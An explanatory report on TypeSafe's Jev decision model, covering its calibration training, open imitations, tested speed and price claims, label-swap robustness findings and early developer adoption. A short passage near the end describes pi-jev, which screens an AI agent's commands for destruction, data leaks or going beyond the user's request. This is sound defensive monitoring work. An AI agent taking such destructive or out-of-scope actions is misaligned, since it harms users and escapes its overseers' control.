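Rewarding only correct answers has a different fault, which is that the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A model that gives "refund" a 70% probability and one that gives it 100% both choose "refund" and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the second model to lower its probability.

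Cross-entropy, the usual penalty in training language models, is also a proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty does. Cheng and colleagues trained their model on a mixture of the two.

Whether RLCD uses the Brier score, or any proper scoring rule, is not public. Tang and Zheng list earlier research on reinforcement learning with such rules as its closest ancestor, and the name would fit. Cheng and colleagues show how this could work when the training data records only what happened after an action, with no list of correct probabilities. Their model draws 32 answers at random from its own probabilities, and its reward is:

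2 × (share of draws that match the outcome) − (share of pairs of draws that agree)

The first part rewards the model for putting probability on what happened, and the second penalizes it for putting all the probability on one answer. Over many examples, the model's reward is highest when its probabilities match how often each outcome occurs, which the Brier score also rewards.

The choice between two proper scoring rules may not matter much. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), an open training recipe, trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with cross-entropy and another with the Brier score. The cross-entropy version scored 78.5 on the paper's held-out decision questions and the Brier version scored 79.6, a difference within the margin of error. Their calibration errors were 0.092 and 0.093. A proper rule rewards accurate probabilities only on the training examples, so a model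 that has learned them for refund messages can still be overconfident about contracts.

### Five open imitations

Tang and Zheng counted at least 15 open systems with interfaces like Jev's in papers from the first nine days. They range from programs that read an unchanged LLM to models with all their weights retrained. *Our Own Jev* (2026) compares the code of several and finds that they differ mainly in where they compute the decision. Tang and Zheng describe the first four models in the table below. The fifth, presented in *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), has a separate judgment head, a small set of extra weights whose scores for the options replace the LLM's token scores. Two of the developers used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

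| Model | Starting model | Source of the probabilities | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| this-that-model-1.0 | 1.88-billion-parameter language model | Label tokens | All weights, cross-entropy and Brier score |
| JevLite | Qwen3-4B | Label tokens | LoRA, cross-entropy and Brier score |
| Visual Jev | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | Option letters | LoRA, on correct answers |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Option letters | An outsider's version of RLCD |
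| Bongard | T5Gemma 2, 4B-4B | Separate judgment head | All text weights, in three stages |

The model this-that-model-1.0 was trained on one laptop graphics card, where it answers a question in 31 milliseconds. Its developers compared it with Jev on 68 geometry questions. NanoJev's developers, who built another imitation, had already put these questions to Jev and published them with its replies. The new model got 64 right. Jev got 52, only slightly more than the 44 it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

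This win is limited in scope, since the model had been trained for this kind of question. Cheng and colleagues report that on tasks resembling the decisions that programs make, their model's accuracy was 0.818, while hosted LLMs scored between 0.837 and 0.968. On arithmetic with several steps, their model scored 0.560 and the hosted models scored 0.98 or more. A second round of training improved its results on the five kinds of task that the training targeted, but on none of the other 13. Small imitations can evidently beat Jev on a task their developers choose, but that doesn't mean they can replace it in general.

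Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki tested the 0.6-billion-parameter version of RLCD on labelling texts for social science, and Tang and Zheng report that the training raised its macro-F1 by about eight points. Using a larger model helped more, since larger models without this training beat its starting model by a wider margin. The best open decision system in the test, judged by median score, was a 4-billion-parameter model that had a plain letter readout and none of this training. The result is weak evidence about TypeSafe's own RLCD, because the developers of this version had to guess what TypeSafe's method involved.

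Bongard is the most ambitious of the five. Its encoder reads the state in both directions, and a separate decoder then takes each question in turn and consults the encoder's results. In a trial with a smaller model, Ding and colleagues forced the encoder to read only forwards, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 64.6%. The encoder had originally learned to read both ways and the researchers didn't retrain it, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change. For each option, Bongard's head computes a score:

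z_i = w · h_i + (W_c h_i) · (W_g g) ÷ √256

In this formula, h_i is the list of numbers inside the model at the end of option i, and g is the list at the end of the whole question. The model learns w, W_c and W_g during training. The first term scores the option alone, and the second relates it to everything in the question, including later options. The two parts of the second term have to be multiplied because if the head only added a number based on g, that number would be the same for every option and the softmax would cancel it out.

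Ding and colleagues first trained Bongard on ordinary judgments. They then taught it to treat different wordings of a question alike, which raised its accuracy on new rephrasings from 75.7% to 85.9%. Finally, they trained it on the results of actions in simulated environments, and its accuracy on questions about such results rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. The three stages took about 85 hours on one graphics processor. The finished model answered 78.05% of 23,900 questions correctly on the public benchmark DecisionBench and ranked fourth of 61 systems. It takes 36 milliseconds to answer a short request and 221 milliseconds to answer 32 questions about one state. Bongard also accepts requests in TypeSafe's format, so a developer can switch to it without rewriting a program.

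### Special heads and ordinary readouts

Bongard's results don't show whether its special head helped, since its developers also changed the starting model and the training. While building Visual Jev, Yu and Yao compared a dedicated decision head with the LLM's ordinary letter readout, keeping the starting model, data and amount of training the same. Both had an average accuracy of 0.761. Another head, with a fixed number of slots, was trained with at most four options and did much worse with eight. Yu and Yao dropped the special heads and used the letter readout.

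JevLite, a model for spotting scam calls, had a slightly higher AUROC than a second model built on the same LLM, 0.972 against 0.950. The second model was trained to write its answer, and its probabilities were then read from its labels. After temperature adjustment, both models had a calibration error of 0.050. JevLite's 0.972 came from a single training run, and combining three runs gave 0.974, which was not significantly different from 0.950. Both models take their probabilities from label tokens, so any real advantage would have to come from JevLite's training.

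*From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) rules out training as a factor by using the same model, with the same weights, to compare a restricted letter readout with letting the model write its answer. The two methods agreed exactly whenever the written answer was valid. The readout did better only on questions where the model had written something that wasn't an option.

By contrast, *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found that trained heads raised AUROC by 0.045 over the answer-token probabilities of the same Qwen3-8B model. But the heads were trained on malware data, and general-purpose models have had little training in judging program files, so the result is better evidence for training on the task than for a particular kind of head.

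How a model reads its options may matter more for consistency. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, which showed models following an option's name over its definition, swapped the names "yes" and "no" between definitions. Laya, an open model that scores each option from a single marker beside it, changed its answer 76.9% of the time. A second open model, which averages over each option's full name and definition, changed its answer 19.5% of the time. The averaging may explain part of the difference, but the models also have different starting points.

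The boundary between a special head and an ordinary readout is blurry. *GLiDE* (2026) has a dedicated output layer for 255 option codes, but initializes it with weights copied from the LLM's own output layer. It also has 16 layers that process text in both directions, while its other 48 process it only forwards.

With a large enough starting model, open systems can match Jev on some tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared models on thousands of judgments about the quality and accuracy of AI-written answers. Jev 1.13 and simple-jev, an open system based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, both scored 88.3%, with a margin of error of ±0.8 points on the difference. Jev's median response time was 152 milliseconds, and simple-jev's was 165. But in Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science test, Jev beat every open decision system. No consistent ranking has emerged, and without Jev's weights nobody can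 tell whether its lead on such tasks comes from its size, data, architecture or RLCD.

### The dispute over novelty

These results have encouraged the objection that Jev repackages old methods. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on how to fine-tune such models, says in its subtitle that LLMs "are already Jev-style decision models". Tang and Zheng trace nearly every part of the interface to earlier work. In 2020, researchers were ranking search results by a model's probabilities for "true" and "false". Others had models classify by filling in a blank with one of a few permitted words.

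Several earlier models also let developers choose new labels for each request, according to *Jev in the Wild* (2026), a study of public projects that use Jev. Some classifiers from 2023 used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. To find refund requests, a developer could give such a model each message along with the statement "This customer wants a refund". GLiClass, from 2025, processes a text and all its possible labels together. GLiNER2, also from 2025, can classify a text and extract information from it in the same request.

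The reply is that the interface, the price and the training are new even if the mathematics isn't. The case for the interface is strong, because a label-probability readout requires the model's token scores, which the services that Cheng and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't provide. A developer could run an open model instead, but would then have to choose the labels, test for position bias, fit a temperature and maintain a server. Jev replaces that work with one documented request. Bongard's developers copied TypeSafe's request format, which suggests that they also saw value in it.

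Price is a weaker argument. Jev is much cheaper than the leading LLMs, but Ibrahim and Zaki tested six open-weight LLMs in its price range, and two had a higher median macro-F1. A buyer who cares most about cost and accuracy may have other choices, though those models would be slower if they wrote out their answers.

Outsiders can't assess the part of the reply about training. TypeSafe's own software for comparing Jev with LLMs prompts the LLMs to state their probabilities in words and doesn't use their token scores. Most early researchers left out the token scores too. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluate a model, 21 have no label-probability baseline. Such a comparison can show that using Jev is better than asking a chatbot how sure it is, but not that RLCD is better than a readout available before Jev. Tang and Zheng propose testing open models of similar cost in three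 forms: untrained, fine-tuned with ordinary label probabilities, and trained specifically for calibration. This would measure what calibration training adds in general, but outsiders could measure what it adds to Jev only if TypeSafe released a version without it.

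## TypeSafe's launch claims and the tests behind them

TypeSafe keeps Jev's training private, but anyone with an account can check its claims about speed and price. In the launch post, Almeida gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. He also claims that Jev never makes type errors and "can't" hallucinate. The most widely repeated figures, that Jev is 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than frontier LLMs, come from tests that TypeSafe designed and ran.

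### Response times

The range of 70 to 500 milliseconds covers the full time from sending a request to receiving the answer. Almeida notes that TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where it also hosts Jev. Customers on other continents should expect longer waits.

Most outside measurements still fall within the range. Tang and Zheng found that most studies reported medians of 150 to 450 milliseconds for a single request. Zhang and Yu (2026), in *EMO-JEV*, measured a median of 250 milliseconds when they used Jev to detect sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humor. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a website about the model, gives a median of 440 to 480 milliseconds. The clearest exception is the test on confidentiality contracts, in which one question took a median of 1.15 seconds.

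The most detailed timings come from edge computing, where programs run on machines near the user instead of in a distant data center. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models*, built a benchmark of 8,280 requests for such a system. In a typical request, a user wants the text in an image read quickly, without the image leaving the site. The model must fill in a form with the service, permitted location, quality and urgency so a scheduler can choose a machine.

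Jev took a median of 274 milliseconds on short requests. When the researchers padded the same requests with irrelevant logs and documents to 16,384 tokens, the median rose to 418 milliseconds. Jev took more than half a second on 0.7% of short requests, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the fastest of the three LLMs in the study. But no short request took less than 200 milliseconds, so the low end of TypeSafe's claimed range may be available only to customers close to its servers.

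### The price of a million requests

At Jev's list price, a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total, cost $42. With ten-token replies, the same requests would cost $210 at the lowest LLM price in Almeida's comparison and $10,500 at the highest. Based on these prices rather than any test, Jev is 5 to 250 times cheaper than the LLMs in the comparison.

The 1,000 tokens have to cover the questions as well as the text. In *What Is Jev?*, Karo (2026) measured a cost of $0.000126 for a request with four questions, which corresponds to 3,000 tokens. A million such requests would cost $126.

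*The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes a larger job that cost less per request. A developer used Jev on 9,081 pairs of shop listings that a matching program had been unsure about. For each pair, Jev judged whether the two listings were for the same product and what the main difference was. The job cost $0.32, used about 840 tokens per pair, and took just over 13 minutes with six requests running at a time. With thresholds of 80% for a match and 20% for a mismatch, Jev settled 70% of the pairs and left the rest for a person. The developer read 50 of the verdicts, disagreed with two and found another two arguable. The developer had never used an LLM for this job because it seemed too expensive, so the run doesn't directly measure savings, but it fits TypeSafe's bet on new uses for cheap judgments.

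Li and colleagues recorded what providers charged for Jev and three inexpensive LLMs on the same requests. They divided each model's fees by the number of forms it filled in without a mistake.

| Test | Jev 1.13 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, four fields | $0.037 | $0.091 | $0.040 | $0.038 |
| Same request padded to 16,384 tokens | $1.04 | $5.46 | $2.73 | $3.37 |
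| Detailed request, eight fields | $0.112 | $0.141 | $0.125 | $0.104 |
| Catalog of 254 services | $0.380 | $0.121 | $0.205 | $0.147 |

*Fees per 1,000 fully correct forms.*

Jev is clearly cheaper on long inputs, but on short ones Qwen cost only 4% more. On forms with eight fields, Jev still cost less per request than Qwen, but it got every field right on only 53% of the forms, compared with 63% for Qwen and 93% for DeepSeek. Finding and repairing the wrong forms would probably cost a company far more than it saved on fees.

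With the largest catalog, Jev cost three times as much as DeepSeek. Jev's fee corresponds to about 8,500 tokens per request, of which the user's message was typically about 50. Almost all the rest was the list of services and the other questions. A shop that wants to sort messages into hundreds of categories should therefore measure the cost on its own requests first.

Nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether $0.042 covers the company's costs. Almeida concedes that he can't prove the price isn't subsidized and says only time can show that it is sustainable, though he expects the price to fall. The electricity could be cheap. Li and colleagues also ran SemIf-Qwen3.5-4B, an open decision model with 4 billion parameters, and measured 22.5 joules per short request. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million requests would cost about 60 cents, while a million such requests to Jev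 cost about $34. But Jev may be much larger, and TypeSafe also has to pay for hardware and staff.

### The four workflow tests

TypeSafe's own tests cover four kinds of office work: sorting security incidents, reviewing records of what AI agents did, processing invoices and handling customer service. Zhang and Yu note that models generated the reference answers, and paddo reports that these were the averaged answers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. TypeSafe's scores therefore measure how closely Jev agrees with two leading LLMs, with no human judgment of which answers are right.

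Jev's agreement with the LLMs can differ substantially from its accuracy. Suppose the two LLMs' averaged answers are right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, and Jev agrees with them on 90. If the ten disagreements are all on questions the LLMs got wrong, Jev is right on all 100. If they are all on questions the LLMs got right, Jev makes the LLMs' ten mistakes plus ten of its own, so it is right on only 80. TypeSafe's method would give Jev the same score in both cases.

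The method is still useful to a company that already trusts one of these LLMs and wants a cheaper replacement, because that company mostly needs to know how often the answers will change. It is much weaker support for Almeida's claim that Jev has "similar levels of intelligence" to existing LLMs on suitable tasks. Results on public benchmarks with answers from people would have been better evidence, but Tang and Zheng found that TypeSafe published none.

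Jev has often trailed LLMs in outside tests with such answers. In *EMO-JEV*, Jev's macro-F1 averaged 62.9% over eight datasets, compared with 67.3% for the best LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev still beat five of the ten combinations of LLM and prompt, and it cost 96.4% less than Gemini.

### The ratios of 193.6 and 444.6

Both headline ratios are at the high end of what TypeSafe claims. Almeida's comparison table lists speeds 40 to 200 times faster for the same level of intelligence. *TypeSafe AI Jev* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by a technology adviser, reports the cost claim as 40 to 400 times cheaper, so the headline cost ratio of 444.6 would be above that range.

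If Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, an LLM that is 193.6 times slower takes between 14 and 97 seconds. An LLM can easily take that long if it reasons at length before answering, but a developer who only wants to sort a message would normally turn the reasoning off or down. An LLM at the top price in Almeida's table would match the cost ratio if it wrote about 170 tokens for every 1,000 it read. An LLM at the bottom price that wrote the same amount would cost only nine times as much as Jev.

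TypeSafe's comparison software may also have raised the ratios, because it makes LLMs write out probabilities, which takes extra time and money. If the company used this software for the workflow tests, a developer who needed only the chosen option would save less by switching to Jev than the ratios suggest.

Independent studies have come close to both ratios in some settings. Tang and Zheng report that Hengyu Li simulated experiments on human populations and found Jev 312 to 455 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. They also report that Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested Jev as a grader of written answers and found it 30 to 220 times faster and 29 to 325 times cheaper than three LLMs from the cheaper "flash" tier. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found Jev about 280 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra but only 13 times faster, at 0.15 seconds against 1.89.

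The gaps are much smaller when the LLM is quick and gives a short answer. On one support ticket, Jevals recorded a time of 0.45 seconds for Jev and 1.38 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across 33 test conditions, Li and colleagues found that Jev was 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the fastest LLM by median time. Tang and Zheng, from the same research group, tested Jev on planning for 6G mobile networks and report that it cost 1.7 times as much per call as DeepSeek.

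TypeSafe's ratios are therefore plausible for a company that sends simple decisions to an expensive model with long reasoning, but they are a poor forecast for one that already uses a small LLM with short replies.

### Busy systems and repeated requests

Even a small difference in speed can matter when requests arrive faster than a system can process them. Li and colleagues allowed four calls to a model at a time and gave each request two seconds to finish. At four requests per second, DeepSeek got 98.3% of requests exactly right and on time, compared with 93.7% for Jev. At 16 per second, Jev still completed more than 90%, but DeepSeek fell to 9.3% because requests spent too long in the queue.

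The collapse depends heavily on the limit of four simultaneous calls. Each DeepSeek call took only about a tenth of a second longer than a Jev call, so a developer who could run eight or more at once would avoid much of the queue. Jev's speed helps most when a provider restricts parallel calls or when each decision has to wait for the one before it.

Li and colleagues then tested a cache, which stores a model's answer and reuses it when the same text comes in again. They sent 300 requests that used only eight different descriptions, and the cache answered 267 to 292 of them. The median time to complete a request, including the simulated work, fell to 60 to 90 milliseconds for Jev and all three LLMs. Tang and Zheng note that caching cut the median difference to less than a millisecond in an earlier version of the study. Caching also removed most of the fees.

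This kind of cache only matches text that is identical apart from minor differences such as spacing. It would help a lot in a system that receives the same automated alert all day, but very little in the shop with the refund requests, whose customers rarely send identical messages. Jev's speed therefore matters for new decisions, and a developer should find out how many of their decisions are new before paying for it.

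### Valid answers that are wrong

A type error is an answer in a form that the program didn't allow, such as "maybe" when the only options are "refund", "exchange" and "other". Almeida claims that Jev never makes one. He argues that a single counterexample would disprove this, and that one is mathematically impossible. His argument is sound if Jev works as TypeSafe describes. According to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Jev discards the scores of every answer except the allowed options before it calculates probabilities, so an unlisted answer can't receive any probability.

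The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. A program that chose at random between "refund", "exchange" and "other" would never make a type error either. The zero error rate follows from how Jev builds its output, so it isn't evidence of how often Jev chooses the right answer. The guarantee saves programmers from writing code to repair malformed replies, but an LLM with constrained decoding offers much the same benefit.

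*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* shows that valid answers can be badly wrong. The researchers gave Jev 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, agent records, security alerts and customer service, areas similar to those in TypeSafe's workflow tests. In a question about an agent's work, for example, "no" meant that no human attention was needed and "yes" meant that a person should inspect the run. The researchers then swapped the names, so that "no" went with the description calling for an inspection, and changed nothing else. A model that followed the descriptions would choose the same description as before and therefore return the opposite name.

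After the swap, Jev chose a different description on 32.5% of the questions. Its AUC (the measure called AUROC in the support-message example) fell from .815 to .581, not far above the .5 of random guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases, fell from 71.3% to 51.6%. Jev made no type errors at any point in the test.

Two controls suggest that the meaning of the names caused this. The same swap changed only 2.1% of Jev's choices when the names were 0 and 1, and 2.0% when they were random strings of letters and digits. Repeating identical requests changed at most 1.3%.

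The test uses a deliberate mismatch that no careful programmer would create, attaching "no" to a description that means yes. But a milder mismatch could easily happen by accident if someone rewrote an option's description and forgot to change its name. Developers can easily avoid this by using neutral names and putting all the meaning in the descriptions. With random strings as names, Jev's balanced accuracy before any swap was 71.5%, about the same as with "yes" and "no". Neutral names don't help with the remaining errors, and even when the names and descriptions agreed, Jev was wrong on more than a quarter of these questions by this measure.

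### The claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate

An LLM hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact, such as a court case that never happened. Jev can't make that particular error because it can't write a court case. Neely calls TypeSafe's claim about hallucination close to "a definitional guarantee", achieved by narrowing what the model may do. paddo quotes TypeSafe itself as describing the claim as "not empirical". The company also publishes a list of Jev's weak spots, so it clearly isn't claiming that Jev is always right.

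However, most people who worry about hallucinations are concerned that a model will assert things its source doesn't support, and Jev can do that by choosing an option. Li and colleagues included requests for services that weren't in the catalog and gave the models an "unsupported" option. With 64 services in the catalog, Jev still assigned 13 of the 30 unsupported requests to a service, compared with 4 for DeepSeek and 3 for GLM. Across five catalog sizes, Jev's count ranged from 4 to 13 and DeepSeek's from 0 to 6.

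The researchers also wrote requests that hinted at a requirement without stating it, where the right answer was "unspecified". Jev filled in 61% of four-field forms correctly for these requests, compared with at least 92% for each of the seven other styles of wording. GLM got 65% right, DeepSeek 53% and Qwen 47%. Jev read unstated requirements into these requests about as often as the LLMs did, though all its answers were valid, including the wrong ones.

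## The first weeks among developers: Vercel and GitHub

Developers could soon try Jev through services they already used. On 16 September, the day after the release, the web-hosting company Vercel added it to its AI Gateway, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. Vercel's *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway* suggests using Jev inside AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Jev could, for example, choose the agent's next tool or decide whether it should continue, try again or stop. Netlify, another hosting company, followed on 17 September. Its customers needed no separate key and paid with their existing credits, according to Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026).

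Shao reported that programmers showed Jev sorting email, spotting writing mistakes and playing games. A more practical reason for the interest, according to *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026), was that companies were already paying for LLMs to make routine decisions, such as where to send a support ticket or whether a transaction looks odd. By the end of September, *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) was calling Jev "quite a cultural phenomenon" in technical communities.

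### The first 24 hours on Vercel

The best-known adoption figure comes from Vercel's blog post of 18 September, *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. Jev reached 10% of the gateway's paid teams within 18 hours and nearly 13% within 24. Its first-day share was twice that of the GPT-5.6 family and more than six times that of Claude Fable 5.1, which implies roughly 6.5% and 2% for those models. No other recent launch in Vercel's comparison reached 7%.

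The post says that Jev reached more than twice as many paid teams as any previous launch, but its chart compares shares of teams, and only for recent launches. Shares are the fairer comparison because later launches tend to reach more teams as a gateway gains customers. Jev is still far ahead by share, which is remarkable for the first model from a company that had been in stealth until that week.

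The figure is weaker evidence of how much anyone used Jev. A "paid team" is a team that pays Vercel, whether or not it paid for Jev, and the post doesn't give the number of requests. A thousand teams that each sent Jev ten test messages would count the same as a thousand that each used it for a million decisions a day.

Trying Jev also cost next to nothing. Vercel's *Jev API, Pricing & Playground* listed the model as free until 25 September under promotional pricing. The page doesn't say when the promotion began, so Jev may not have been free on the first day. Even at TypeSafe's list price, 1,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each would have cost about four cents.

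The other launches also differed in that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1 were new versions of models many teams already knew, and a team whose software worked well could wait a week before switching. Jev was a new kind of model, so more teams may have been curious to try it, though interest based on curiosity fades sooner than interest based on need.

One day of use can't support Vercel's conclusion that the launch shows how quickly a specialized model can "find a place in production", meaning in software that real customers depend on. A company would normally test a model on its own data for longer than a day before relying on it, and many of the 13% may have only tested it. In the same post, Vercel calls lasting adoption the next test.

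### 2,170 projects on GitHub

Programmers share code on the website GitHub, where each project has a repository that holds its files and their history. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reported over 3,000 repositories exploring Jev after five days. *Jev in the Wild* counted 2,170 as of 22 September, after checking what each one did.

The researchers, from Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, first searched GitHub for Jev-related keywords and for code that calls TypeSafe's service. They then removed duplicates and had an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Max inspect every candidate. The agent accepted a project only if its public code or documentation clearly showed Jev doing a concrete task. It was meant to reject projects that only mentioned Jev and general-purpose connectors with no application of their own.

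The agent then labeled each accepted project with its field, the kinds of decision Jev made and the question types it used. A second agent, running the same model, reviewed the field labels and the main decisions about which projects to include. When the two agents disagreed, the researchers went back to the repository to decide.

This is a sensible way to sort thousands of projects in a few days, but two copies of one model can easily make the same mistake, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The results also include 175 projects under "SDKs & Tools" (an SDK is a kit for connecting programs to a service). Either these projects also had concrete applications, or the agents applied the exclusion rule loosely. The total is probably about right, since removing all 175 would still leave almost 2,000 projects.

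Developers created 1,865 of the repositories, or 86%, in the week after Jev's release. The other 305 already existed and added Jev. Games and simulations were the largest of the paper's 18 subcategories, with 227 projects, but no field dominated:

| Field | Examples | Projects | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and expert tasks | Professional work, dialogue | 387 | 31 |
| Search and memory | Classification, finding data | 381 | 37 |
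| Software engineering | Code quality, development workflows | 308 | 15 |
| Simulation and control | Games, robots | 252 | 8 |
| Routing and automation | Choosing models and tools | 250 | 364 |
| Infrastructure and other | SDKs, research | 242 | 169 |
| Interface agents | Operating websites and phones | 175 | 271 |
| Safety and governance | Approvals, security | 175 | 44 |

The most common purpose, in 77% of projects, was to judge an attribute of something, such as whether a message is a complaint. Just over half the projects used Jev to score or rank things, and 31% used it to choose an action. These shares overlap because most projects used Jev for more than one purpose. The mix varied by field. Choosing an action made up 52% of the purposes recorded for simulation and control, where a program has to make a move, and 47% for interface agents.

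Developers used Choice in 81.0% of projects, Noul in 72.2% and Score in 45.4%. All three appeared together in 36.8%, so about four in five projects with a Score also had the other two types. A Score may be most useful alongside other questions, as in the shop's refund program, but in the first week many developers were probably also trying out everything Jev offered.

### Stars, repositories and production use

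A GitHub star is a bookmark that any user can add without running the code. *Jev in the Wild* treats stars as a sign of public attention and finds that attention concentrated in a few fields. Routing and automation has 11.5% of the projects but 41.4% of the stars.

Most of that attention probably had little to do with Jev. Of the roughly 220,000 stars in the paper's table, the 1,865 new repositories had only 43,750, an average of about 23 each. The 305 older projects had the other 176,000 or so, about 80% of the total and an average of about 577 each. If a popular tool with 50,000 stars adds Jev as an optional feature, all 50,000 count, including those from years before Jev existed. The high average for routing could come from a few well-known tools that added Jev. According to the paper, stars measure interest in whole repositories, and a few prominent projects may hold many of them.

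Counting repositories avoids this problem but has others. A programmer can create a repository in minutes, and a coding agent can fill it with a working demonstration in an afternoon. The researchers worked from code and documentation, so their labels describe what a program is built to do. A project that ran once counts the same as one that handles thousands of requests a day.

The count can also underestimate use, because the study covers only public repositories and companies usually keep their software private. A bank could use Jev in private code to check a million transactions a day without adding to the total.

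The 305 older projects are the study's best evidence of practical interest, because their developers chose to change a working program, but some may have added Jev as an experiment or as one option among many. TypeSafe and the gateways could provide much better evidence of production use by counting the customers still sending requests after a month and how many requests they send.

### Inside the projects

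*Jev in the Wild* traces the code of seven projects, which show more clearly than the totals how much of the work Jev does. One of them, Jev Ultrafast, operates a web browser. At each step, the program sends Jev the user's goal, the most recent actions, and a list of the controls on the page, such as buttons and search boxes, with their labels and current values.

The program uses a single request to get the next operation, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and the control it should act on. Jev answers each question independently, so its choice of control can't depend on its choice of operation. The program therefore requests a control for every type of operation and ignores the ones it doesn't need. Requesting the operation first and the control afterwards would take two requests per step. At a quarter of a second per request, a 20-step task would then spend about ten seconds waiting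 for Jev instead of five. Jev can't write the words for a search box, so a small language model does that.

TypeSafe Mario plays a video game in a similar loop. The program reads the emulator's memory and describes the player's position, the terrain and the nearby enemies. Jev picks one of a few permitted controller moves, which the emulator carries out for several frames before the program sends another request. Ordinary code handles the timing calculations. Each request also contains a Noul about whether a forward jump would be useful and a Score for immediate danger, but only the Choice determines the move. Because a project can include question types that don't affect its decisions, the 36.8% figure doesn't mean that all those projects needed all three types.

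Another of the seven, jev-router, picks which class of language model should handle each new request to an assistant. A user's explicit choice takes precedence, and if Jev's answer is missing or invalid, the program stays with the current model. Checking a 1,000-token request with Jev costs about $0.00004, while sending it to an LLM at $10 per million input tokens costs $0.01, not counting the reply. The checks pay for themselves if they divert one request in 200 to a model at $0.20 per million. That leaves out the harm done when a hard question goes to a weak model, which could easily outweigh the saving.

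Tax-doc-classifier is closer to ordinary office work. It extracts the text of each page in a PDF and uses Jev to identify which US tax form the page belongs to and what kind of page it is. For some families of forms, it then sends Jev a second, narrower question to separate the main form from its schedules, the attachments that give further details. The program accepts the result if the confidence is high enough and can set the page aside if it isn't.

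When there are two steps, the program uses the lower of the two confidences. This makes the result look safer than it is, because either step could be wrong. Adding the two chances of error, as in the refund example, would be more cautious.

Some developers gave Jev little power to act. In pi-jev, Jev checks the commands that an AI agent is about to run and judges whether each might destroy something, leak data or go beyond the user's request. By default, a flagged command produces a warning but can still run. A stricter setting asks the user to confirm it. Jev Review uses Jev to point out risky changes in code and leaves the verdict to a human reviewer. Such defaults are sensible for a model that was a week old, but they also mean a project can include Jev without relying on it.

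### The case that it was hype

Five weeks after the launch, the newsletter writer Alex Ewerlöf argued in *The rise and fall of Jev hype* (2026) that the enthusiasm had collapsed. He blamed TypeSafe's marketing, which he said combined famous names, sweeping claims and unexplained jargon. His examples included the link to ChatGPT, the statement that Jev "can't" hallucinate, and RLCD, which the company named but didn't describe. He also complained that an open model, Laya, had shown the basic idea more than a year earlier.

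His criticism of the marketing is largely fair. TypeSafe's ratios of 193.6 and 444.6 describe favorable cases, and the claim about hallucination is true only in a narrow sense. Some press coverage made stronger claims than the company did. Constantin's headline, in the version prepared for sharing online, says Jev "beat GPT-5.6". Vercel's figures support that only for the number of teams that tried each model on its first day.

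Ewerlöf says he can "only speculate" about why the collapse happened. He suggests that people who tried Jev found that it was wrong more often than ordinary language models and that open models could offer better value, depending on the task.

An early trial published by 虎嗅网 on 20 September gives some support to the first point. On 50 customer-service questions in Chinese, Jev got about 64% to 65% right. It was the fastest and cheapest model in the trial, at 0.73 seconds per question and $0.002 for the whole set. But MiniMax M3, from the trial's stronger group of models, got about five more questions right and cost only $0.0035 more. The article attributes the excitement more to the founders' past employers and the novelty of the launch than to Jev's performance.

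The trial was small, with a margin of error of about 13 points on Jev's result, and TypeSafe describes English as Jev's primary language. The marking was also strict. Jev lost points for a severity score of 1.99 because the rule for calling in a person required 2.00. A Score of 1.99 can mean that Jev gave a 99% probability to level 2, the right level, and 1% to level 1. A threshold of 1.5 would have sent the case to a person. Developers who set the threshold at 2.00 would blame Jev for errors that came partly from their own code.

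Other people's opinions of Jev improved after a closer look. Raschka, who has long experience with classifiers, first thought he could easily build the same thing, then found that Jev worked better than he had expected. He still doubts that it would beat a classifier built for one narrow task, and thinks its advantage is that it handles many different tasks quickly and cheaply.

The usage data stop too early to confirm or refute a collapse. Vercel's figures cover one day, and the GitHub study ends on 22 September, almost four weeks before Ewerlöf's article. A week of data can't show that momentum lasted, although the study describes "strong and sustained momentum". The data do show that early interest went beyond talk, since thousands of developers called the model or wrote code for it.

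Ewerlöf's conclusion is milder than his title. He writes that some companies use Jev, that it is "not completely hype" and that decision models in general are on the rise. He believes open models now serve most uses, but gives no figures. OpenAI's release of a competing service on 6 October fits his view that interest in decision models outlasted the excitement about Jev.

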